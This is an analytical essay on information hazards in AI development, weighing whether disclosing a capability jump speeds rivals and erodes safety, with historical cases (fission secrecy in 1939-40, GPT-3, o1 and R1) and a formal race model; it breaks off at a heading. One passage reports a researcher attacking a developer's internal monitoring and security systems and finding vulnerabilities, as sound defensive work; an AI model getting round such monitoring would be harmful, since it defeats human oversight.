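# Information hazards in AI development: when disclosing a possible capability jump could worsen the race between developers

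## The argument for withholding, and the terms it uses

An information hazard, or "infohazard", is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The usual examples are weapon designs and the genomes of dangerous viruses. In AI development, the term also covers news of progress. A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or faster than the recent trend. A developer that hears of a rival's jump may hurry to catch up and may spend less on safety. This pressure is called race dynamics, and it affects every developer that fears others may reach a capability first. Anyone who learns of a jump early therefore has to ask whether telling people about it would do more harm than keeping quiet.

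In November 2026, two leading developers made opposite choices about disclosing evidence of their progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it could speed up other developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI published internal measurements of its progress, knowing that competitors would read them.

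A single researcher may also have to make this choice. Suppose she gives an internal model, one that her laboratory has trained but not released, a set of problems that every earlier model failed to solve, and it solves most of them. The problems may have been in the training data, the grading script may have a bug, or the model may be far more capable than its predecessors. Checking will take weeks. In the meantime she can tell nobody, a few colleagues, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or everyone.

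Something close to this has happened. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that the company had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After one upgrade, answers to questions that some staff had long thought about began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He calls the experience "deeply surreal".

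### What counts as an information hazard

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm directly or help someone to do it. Because the definition requires only a risk, an article on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in a summary of the paper. Where nobody has a specific reason to suspect danger, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", to avoid calling all of biology an information hazard. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

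He sorts information hazards partly by what passes from one person to another, and four of his types matter for AI developers. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. The AI equivalent would be a file of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with the hardware can use to run the model. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without such detail. For example, a well-prepared physicist may need only the idea of using fission for a bomb. Deep learning looks exposed to idea hazards, since Pachocki describes it as a field in which researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and a rival that hears such an insight in one sentence can skip those years.

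An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to something people already know. Pachocki's essay contains an example. OpenAI tracks log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is well known that models improve as this number falls, but Pachocki names a particular window, about 0.68 to 0.7, in which he expects "further transformative capabilities"; the model that began solving the mathematics problems stood at about 0.76. He names the window to argue for shared limits and safety standards, but a competitor can treat it as a target. Bostrom saw this difficulty in defence planning, where the better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

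In a signalling hazard, people infer a hidden fact about someone from what that person says or does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If a developer moves computing power and staff towards internal use, outsiders can infer how fast it is automating its own research, even if it announces no results.

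Bostrom leaves false information out of his definition because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. If the researcher's grading script had a bug, then "our model has made a leap" is false, and spreading it is not an information hazard in his sense. Yet a rival's managers who believe the claim have the same reason to bring a release forward as if it were true. Whether the claim is true therefore makes little difference to the harm until somebody discovers the error, but it makes a large difference to the benefit, since a government that prepares for a system that does not exist has mostly wasted its effort. A false claim that rivals believe thus has a worse balance of harm and good than a true one.

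When she has to decide, she cannot tell which kind she has. She can truthfully report only that this model got this score on this test and that nobody has checked the score. That statement is true in either case, so it fits Bostrom's definition, even if her listeners draw a false conclusion from it.

### Misuse and competition

People who hesitate to publish an AI result may worry about misuse, meaning that someone will use the information, such as a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, to do damage with a system. Or they may worry about how other developers will react. The argument for withholding concerns only the second worry.

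Misuse takes a reader who wants to do damage. Competition does not, and Bostrom's illustration is homely: the rival job applicant knew more and got the job. He calls the risk that a competitor gains strength from information, and so weakens our own position, a competitiveness hazard. That is a loss to one firm, however, whereas the argument for withholding alleges a loss to everybody, through systems that developers build faster and test less. (Bostrom's neighbouring category, the enemy hazard, is closer to what governments fear: a hostile party becomes stronger and so more of a threat.)

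A laboratory usually has both a private and a public reason to withhold information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave both in one sentence when he defended the cuts to METR's report. He wrote that sharing the details would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster"; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement. Because both reasons favor silence, outsiders cannot tell from the silence alone how much each one influenced the decision.

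One document can create both hazards. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with their counterparts abroad, notes that many evaluations depend on special methods for drawing a dangerous capability out of a model, and that sharing those methods could help people misuse that capability. The score from the same evaluation may show a rival how strong the model is. Deleting the method to prevent misuse would not remove the score or any effect it has on the race.

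### "Infohazard" or "exfohazard"

Some writers on AI risk object to using Bostrom's word in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info* that "infohazard" should be kept for the odder case of information that the hearer would not want to be told. His standard example is a spoiler for a novel. By contrast, knowing a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials would not hurt the person who knew it, and might well profit him, but society would rather that nobody knew than that everybody did. Yudkowsky thinks that "infohazard" has picked up mystical connotations from the personal case, and he does not want them attached to the more mundane collective one. He first preferred "sociohazard", then a reader's coinage, "outfohazard", and finally "exfohazard", because his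 mind kept changing the reader's word to that.

Thane Ruthenis uses the new word in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, defining an exfohazard as information that is harmless for an individual to know but dangerous once it is widely known. His main example is "AI capability insights". One reply to Yudkowsky instead defends the broad sense of "infohazard" because people in biodefence already use it, and proposes "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower. Convergence Analysis regards the narrow sense of "infohazard" as a plain misunderstanding of Bostrom.

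Yudkowsky's distinction helps explain who would have to withhold news of a capability jump. Every rival would be glad to have the news, so any restraint has to come from the people who already have it, and they may not agree that it is dangerous. Ruthenis points out that alignment researchers (those who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) have very different pictures of where the risk lies, so a claim that one guards as an exfohazard seems trivial or absurd to another.

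### Existence, method and position

How much a rival gains depends on what a disclosure contains. Existence information is the knowledge that something can be done. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Method information is the knowledge of how to do it. Most of what Anthropic withheld was method information, and McCandlish describes the withheld material as "exactly what is driving the speedup".

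Position information is knowledge of how far along a given developer is. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures (also called loss figures) are almost purely of this kind. They don't explain how to build the model, but Pachocki concedes that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Rivals can use such figures directly, as Microsoft soon did. With OpenAI's permission, it reported its own base model's score on the same text, 0.819, and placed itself in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic also published loss curves for Claude on 4 December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

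A single announcement often mixes these kinds of information. If the researcher says publicly that her laboratory's model solved the problems, rivals learn that a model can solve them and that her laboratory has one that does. They learn nothing about the method unless she adds that the gain came from a change in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. That remark would narrow their search considerably. A rumour that some laboratory "is far ahead", with no hint of what its system can do, reveals little beyond that laboratory's position. Information about position goes out of date within months because every laboratory keeps advancing, but the knowledge that something is possible lasts.

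### The five premises

The argument for withholding runs as follows.

1. Disclosure changes what rivals believe or know.
2. They respond by speeding up.
3. They buy the speed with safety.
4. Withholding would keep the information from them for long enough to matter.
5. The harm exceeds the good that others would do with the information.

Therefore, whoever knows of the possible capability jump should not disclose it.

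The argument holds only if all five premises do. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance. This estimate is crude because the first four premises are matters of degree. A rival that half believes a claim may speed up slightly and cut one test out of ten, leaving little harm to weigh against the good in premise 5.

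Disclosure can change what rivals believe only if they don't already know or assume its content. A laboratory whose own model solved the same problems last week learns only that another developer has solved them too. The news must also be specific enough to act on. If it is an unverified claim, meaning that nobody outside the claimant has been able to check it, rivals must also find it credible.

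The belief must then lead them to go faster, which it might not do. A developer that thinks it is hopelessly behind might give up or seek an agreement, and one that already uses every chip it can get has little room to accelerate. Researchers use formal race models to study how developers respond to news of an opponent's progress. Charnock and colleagues describe one way disclosure could speed up competitors, in which a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use and its competitors "feel compelled to accelerate their own internal AI R&D in response". They present this as a possibility and cite no examples.

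Premise 3 is that the extra speed comes at the expense of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strong incentive for developers to cut corners in testing if doing so would let them take the lead in capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds other ways a race might make systems less safe, including less time to work on alignment and programmers loosening the restraints on their systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, builds the premise into its definition of competitive dynamics, as a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases. But the argument requires more than an incentive to cut corners. The disclosure in question must lead the rival to do less safety work than it would have done anyway. A developer could instead speed up by renting more computers and still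 run every test it had planned. Even then, the world would have fewer months to solve the alignment problem before the next system arrived, and a defender of the premise can count that as a loss of safety too.

Whether secrecy lasts "long enough" depends on the time between the day of disclosure and the day rivals would have found out anyway, through a leak, by inference or by getting the same result themselves. For premise 4 to hold, something useful has to happen in that interval, such as the completion of a safety test or the arrival of a government's own evaluators. A commenter on Ruthenis's post applies the same measure to individuals, arguing that if he would have discovered a hazard on his own a week later, the person who told him of it can bind him to silence for only that week. Bostrom gives a reason to expect short intervals when the jump is large, because secrets may leak faster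 as the technological gap grows, and it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of technology beyond what the enemy has. He also warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may infer that the idea is valuable.

Even if secrecy succeeds, the delay that premise 4 requires could intensify the race that withholding is meant to calm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that could agree to slow down together but see a rival's new capability only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement.

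Premise 5 is true only if the harm from a faster race outweighs the good that other people could do with the disclosed information. Charnock and colleagues expect that, with this information, governments and outside experts would track dangerous capabilities earlier and find faults that developers overlook. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for a requirement that laboratories publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI systems, so that the public can discuss the risks and safeguards.

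It must also outweigh what a partial disclosure would achieve. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can avoid most of the harm by publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the sensitive ones to regulators or trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. If they are right, the argument may count against public disclosure but leave the researcher free, or even obliged, to tell a government body. But each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, which makes premise 4 relevant again.

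Bostrom cautions that policies of restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The researcher deciding whether to disclose a surprising result is such an insider. Her employer keeps its commercial lead if she says nothing, and most of the people who would benefit from a warning cannot ask for one.

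## What rivals learn from a disclosure, and from silence

News of a capability jump helps a rival only if it removes something that was holding the rival back. Doubt, ignorance of the method and a shortage of computers can all hold a developer back, but an announcement won't fix the shortage. The same news may therefore save one rival half a year and be useless to another, so premise 1 (disclosure changes what rivals believe or know) can be true of some rivals and false of others. Premise 4 (silence keeps the information from rivals for long enough to matter) depends on how soon they would overcome the obstacle on their own.

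### What each kind of information is worth

Existence information can lead a rival to start a project by reducing its doubt about whether the work can succeed. Suppose a rival's managers think a new training approach has a 10 per cent chance of working. The project would cost $100 million and success would be worth $500 million, so the expected return is $50 million and they don't start it. Then another developer shows that the approach works, and the managers need only judge whether their own team can reproduce it. If they put that chance at 60 per cent, the expected return rises to $300 million, and they start the project although they have learned nothing technical. They will probably also persist for longer, because a team that knows the approach works will treat a failed run as a sign of a bug to find.

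Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first man did. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

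Knowing the method behind an advance shortens a rival's search for a way to reproduce it. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. A rival with the full method could skip many of those experiments. It would still have to carry out the final run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

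Competent outsiders can also rebuild a method from fragments. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked. They started from an official report and extrapolated beyond it as far as their knowledge allowed, and by early 1946 they had compiled a volume for publication. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that former bomb scientists were arguing at the time that there was "no secret to be kept". But the Pennsylvania group had a large advantage, since everyone already knew that the bomb worked.

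A rival can use position information, such as OpenAI's loss figures, to decide how much to spend and how soon to release, though this information does not by itself shorten any technical work. A developer that reports an unusually good score also shows everyone that such a score is attainable.

### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide what to publish. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). News that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it reached America that January, and physicists in Washington demonstrated the effect soon afterwards. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) includes a photograph recording the demonstration. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others. If it did, a chain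 reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He now asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

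Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris containing the words "Joliot's experiments secret" and concluded that the physicist Frédéric Joliot was working on fission. The telegram may have concerned something else, but the guess was correct, so a mere mention of secrecy had pointed a competitor to the right subject.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later cable a request to hold back results. To justify such a request, he had to explain that fission might make bombs possible. No cable followed for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, which gave the French good reason to expect that Fermi would publish first. In mid-March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

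Physicists at Columbia had independently found the same thing. Under pressure from Szilard and Edward Teller, Fermi asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers, and Szilard's friends began recruiting other physicists. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future publications. By early April, the physicists in Paris were the main group that had not yet agreed.

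Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing both the credit and the money for developing nuclear power if others published first. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, which they knew of only through two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. In Weart's view, an American press release also led them to think that the important facts were already leaking out, though it concerned a different and harmless effect. They believed, too, that physicists everywhere were hard at work on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

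On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French note convinced many physicists that it was a real prospect. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks the French work may also have helped to start Soviet research.

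This is strong historical evidence for premise 1, and also shows what kind of news has an effect. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the prospect of a bomb as "common knowledge" in 1939, and newspapers had written about it. But physicists seem to have needed a measurement from a respected laboratory before they went to their governments. The measurement was too high, and only a few laboratories could readily have checked it.

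### What censorship achieved in 1940

The war changed many scientists' minds about publishing. By the end of 1939, those in France, Germany and Britain were withholding their fission results, while publication in the United States continued almost unhindered. In February 1940, Szilard held back his long paper on reactor design. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and their measurement showed that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, sided with Szilard, and the result went unpublished.

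German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

But the Germans had taken less than a year to run the experiment themselves. Had they run it correctly, secrecy would have kept the number from them for only months, but their mistake extended the delay to years. A laboratory deciding today whether to withhold a result cannot count on its rivals making such a mistake. It can, however, consider whether a careful competitor might get the result wrong, because withholding the correct answer avoids exposing the competitor's error.

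Ideas were harder to keep secret than measurements. Weart lists groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union that all realised, between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor would run if someone found a suitable moderator. Concealing that idea from any of them would have gained nothing, although Weart believes that publishing Szilard's detailed calculations would still have greatly stimulated reactor work.

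Another leak came from people who did not know their results were sensitive. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen the connection to fission.

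The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise a voluntary system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which passed the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors were to get credit later, with the original date on the paper, which removed one of the motives behind Joliot's refusal. Within weeks the committee had imposed full censorship on American fission research without government involvement. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a report on element 94, plutonium, in January 1941, but it appeared only after the war. By the time the editor of the *Physical Review* asked the president of the American Physical Society whether to stop publication, he had a list of 18 letters and articles, according to APS News (2024).

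### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, noticed the censorship in 1942 while serving as a Red Army lieutenant. Recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He inferred that Western scientists were building a nuclear weapon and had classified their work, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts.

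This is a pure example of Bostrom's signalling hazard, since Flyorov learned a hidden fact by noticing that other physicists had stopped publishing. He could infer it because physicists had published freely on the subject until then and many of them stopped at the same time. He also knew enough to recognise what the missing papers would have been about.

The effect of his letter is less certain. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, a magazine article, describes Stalin summoning leading academicians and accusing them of neglecting the problem. But Soviet leaders had other sources. Seventeen months after the French note of April 1939 and its successors had spread through the journals, the censorship was only a few months old, and the papers already published were enough for some Soviet readers. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of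 USSR* used recent papers, most of them published abroad, to argue that a chain reaction was feasible. Soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, intelligence sources reported that Britain and the United States were launching large weapons projects, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. An archive's introduction to a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, attributes Stalin's first small programme, of late 1942 and early 1943, to prodding by Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports.

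The Soviet Union learned largely from open papers that a bomb might be possible, and learned of the Allied effort both from spies and from the silence of American journals. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (1992) describes how intelligence officers later provided a channel between Los Alamos, where the Americans developed the bomb, and Kurchatov's laboratory. Flyorov's letter shows that silence can reveal a secret, but it doesn't prove that the Soviet programme would have started later if the journals had hidden the gap in publication.

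### GPT-3 as a demonstration

The most closely studied case in AI is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The paper's main lesson was that a developer could get striking new abilities by making a familiar kind of model much larger. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces what other developers did next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper, while Meta took 23 months to produce a model explicitly meant to replicate GPT-3.

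Ben Cottier, who conducted the study, attributes the difference to what each developer lacked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seem not to have known how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size, until the paper showed it. Most others lacked computing power or experienced staff. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3, and one of its lead contributors blamed a shortage of chips.

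GPT-3 seems to have sped up work on language models that DeepMind had already begun. Cottier, in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving said that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. He is very uncertain about this estimate, and he could not separate the effect of the paper from that of insider knowledge or later publicity.

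That guess rests on thin evidence. Cottier first estimated how early GPT-3 had arrived by taking a weighted average of three expected dates: June 2022 and July 2020, from two readings of the trend in computing power, and May 2021, from a researcher's offhand remark. The average was 11 months after the real date. He then judged that the actual speed-up had been smaller. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

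OpenAI staff had tried to avoid hype in the paper, and interest surged only after people with access to the model began showing on Twitter what it could do. Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important accelerating factor in the cases he studied. If he is right, a dry technical disclosure may influence rivals less than a demonstration their managers can watch, even when both reveal that the same capability exists.

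OpenAI had also kept GPT-3 private for a while. Cottier thinks that the model finished training in October 2019 and that the paper could have come out four months sooner. A staff member said the wait was tense because another group might publish first. Cottier estimates that without the GPT-3 and scaling papers, it would have taken six more months for anyone else to discover either the model's capabilities or the regularities behind them. Joliot's team also misjudged how close its rivals were, and in both cases the fear of being overtaken was a reason to publish. Insiders who say that "the others are about to get there anyway" should therefore have some evidence of how close the others are.

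DeepMind also kept quiet about Gopher, which it finished training in December 2020. Cottier thinks it held the paper back nine months longer than necessary. For most of 2021, outsiders who judged by announcements would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

### o1 and R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, a type of model that learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI cites reasoning models as evidence for the four-minute-mile effect, because several laboratories followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. It estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and, speculatively, that training o1 took ten times as many.

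Rivals learned from o1 mainly that this kind of training worked on a large scale. OpenAI did not publish the method, but DeepSeek already had part of what it needed. In February 2024 it had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm (a way of training by trial and reward) that it later used for R1. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that it released in December 2024 and would have wanted anyway. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which on these estimates is about four-fifths of the total for R1.

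Most of the computation went into a model that DeepSeek needed anyway, and the algorithm, GRPO, predated o1. The o1 announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more effort into the final stage of training, or to do it sooner. Without a record of DeepSeek's plans before September 2024, nobody outside the company can say how many months sooner. The four months between the releases of o1 and R1 are not a measure of the time saved, since DeepSeek could follow so quickly partly because it had already done some of the work, such as developing the algorithm.

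### How far behind the followers are

A broader way to estimate how long a lead lasts is to compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and calculated how long ago the leading model had last scored no higher, within statistical error. The average gap was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later comparisons in particular fields.

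| Period or date of estimate | What Epoch AI compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | General capability, open model statistically level | 4 months |
| January to May 2026 | General capability, open model's score strictly higher | 6 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
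| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The four-month figure probably understates how far behind the followers are. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put it at nearly eight months. The average gap in Epoch AI's scores is 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since R1, but warns that the tests use simple set-ups instead of the coding tools developers train their models to use.

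These figures measure the time from one public release to another, not how long a secret lasted. A developer may have used its model internally for months before releasing it. The followers in the table could also study the leaders' products, whereas rivals could not study a model that a laboratory kept secret. Both points suggest that news of an internal model could stay useful to rivals for longer than four months.

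Other closed developers, however, are much closer rivals. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models whose Epoch AI scores fell within 1.4 points of one another, well inside the margin of error. If one of these companies concealed an ordinary advance, it might gain only a few weeks on the others. A capability jump would by definition be larger than the recent trend, so the lead might be longer, but there are few cases from which to estimate it.

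### How information gets out anyway

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that they move from richer laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and also in the other direction. Researchers also talk, and at least two developers at leading laboratories told Cottier informally that information sometimes leaks among peers. He points to a 2020 press article that seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 11 months before its announcement. Such talk easily spreads existence and position information. A complete method is harder to pass on in conversation, though a departing engineer may remember much of it.

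Rivals can fill the gaps in a developer's disclosures from other people's publications. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a tool with many of the same functions, and Meta used it to build a replica of the model. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published dataset, tool or smaller model makes the unreleased model easier to rebuild. He estimates that the replica's final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for the original, though much of the saving came from better chips rather than shared knowledge.

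Once a developer releases a model, rivals can train their own weaker models on its outputs, a method called distillation. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) can be enough to distill R1, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark where R1 scored 97.3. Smaller ones did worse, and distilled models may be weaker outside the benchmarks their developers tuned them for. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it.

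How fast distillation works in practice is disputed. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a blog post by ignacyr, reports that a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, without offering public proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too short to train such a model. That may be true of training the whole model, but a late round of training on another model's answers could take much less time.

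A developer can close this channel completely by not releasing the model. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for an internal model, because rivals cannot query it or copy its answers, and perhaps only a few staff know about it. Rivals can still hire those staff, hear rumours and watch where the developer puts its computers.

### When withholding buys time

Cottier's estimates suggest that silence about GPT-3 would have delayed the best-equipped rivals by about six months. It would have made very little difference to a laboratory such as EleutherAI, which had the idea but lacked the chips to train such a model.

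Withholding a result is most useful when capable rivals still doubt that it can be achieved. It is also more useful for an expensive or error-prone measurement than for an idea that several groups could have on their own. Everyone who has the result must keep quiet. Szilard's scheme failed because one laboratory stayed outside it, and McMillan and Abelson accidentally revealed part of the route to plutonium. Secrecy is easier for a laboratory that is almost alone in having a result than for an industry in which three companies are a few weeks apart.

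The silence must also look ordinary. If a laboratory normally announces a record score within days, its competitors may notice when the announcements stop, as Flyorov did. If it always waits two months, they can infer less from its silence. This is a reason to delay every result by the same period rather than keep only the most important ones secret.

Finally, the holder needs something useful to do that can be finished in the time silence provides. The researcher with the surprising mathematics score needs weeks to check it. An unreleased model can probably stay private for that long, and if the score proves false, she will have avoided a false alarm. A government evaluation might take a few months. Learning to control a much more capable system might take years, and neither the GPT-3 estimates nor the current gaps between developers give a laboratory reason to expect that silence would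 provide that much time.

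## How knowledge of a rival's position changes speed and safety

If the news gets out and a rival believes it, the size of the rival's lead or lag may affect whether it speeds up (premise 2) and sacrifices safety to do so (premise 3). In some formal models of this choice, rivals take fewer risks when they know their relative positions.

### A race in which safety costs performance

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, that is fixed during the race, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its performance is x − s, so any increase in safety lowers performance by the same amount. The team with the highest performance wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

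A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, which measures how much less the team values a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Most of the examples below use e = 0.5, so a team considers a rival's success half as good as its own.

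Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a gap of Δ between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which the laggard values at (1 − e)s. The two options are equally good when

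s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, where Δ is the gap, the laggard has a reason to undercut it. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e, matching the paper's formula. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but the threat of being overtaken makes the leader less careful.

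Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, but knows only that the other team's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Suppose also that both teams set their safety at the same fraction, k, of their capability. A team with capability x then has performance (1 − k)x, so the more capable team wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ.

If this team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, it runs an extra risk of ε whenever it would have won anyway, which costs it εx/μ on average. In return it beats rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, and its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ). Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own and so gains it e times its safety level, or ekx. The cost and the gain balance when

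ekx/((1 − k)μ) = x/μ, which gives k = 1/(1 + e).

Each team's safety is therefore x/(1 + e), again with a maximum of 1. The paper's general formula for n teams is x/(en − e + 1), which reduces to the same expression when n is 2. At e = 0.5, a team with capability 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and any team with capability 1.5 or more takes every precaution. Stronger teams choose more safety because they expect to win even with the added precautions.

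Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that don't even know their own capability. These teams all choose the same safety level, which for two teams is μ/(2e), capped at 1. They saw this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

### When publicity makes the race safer

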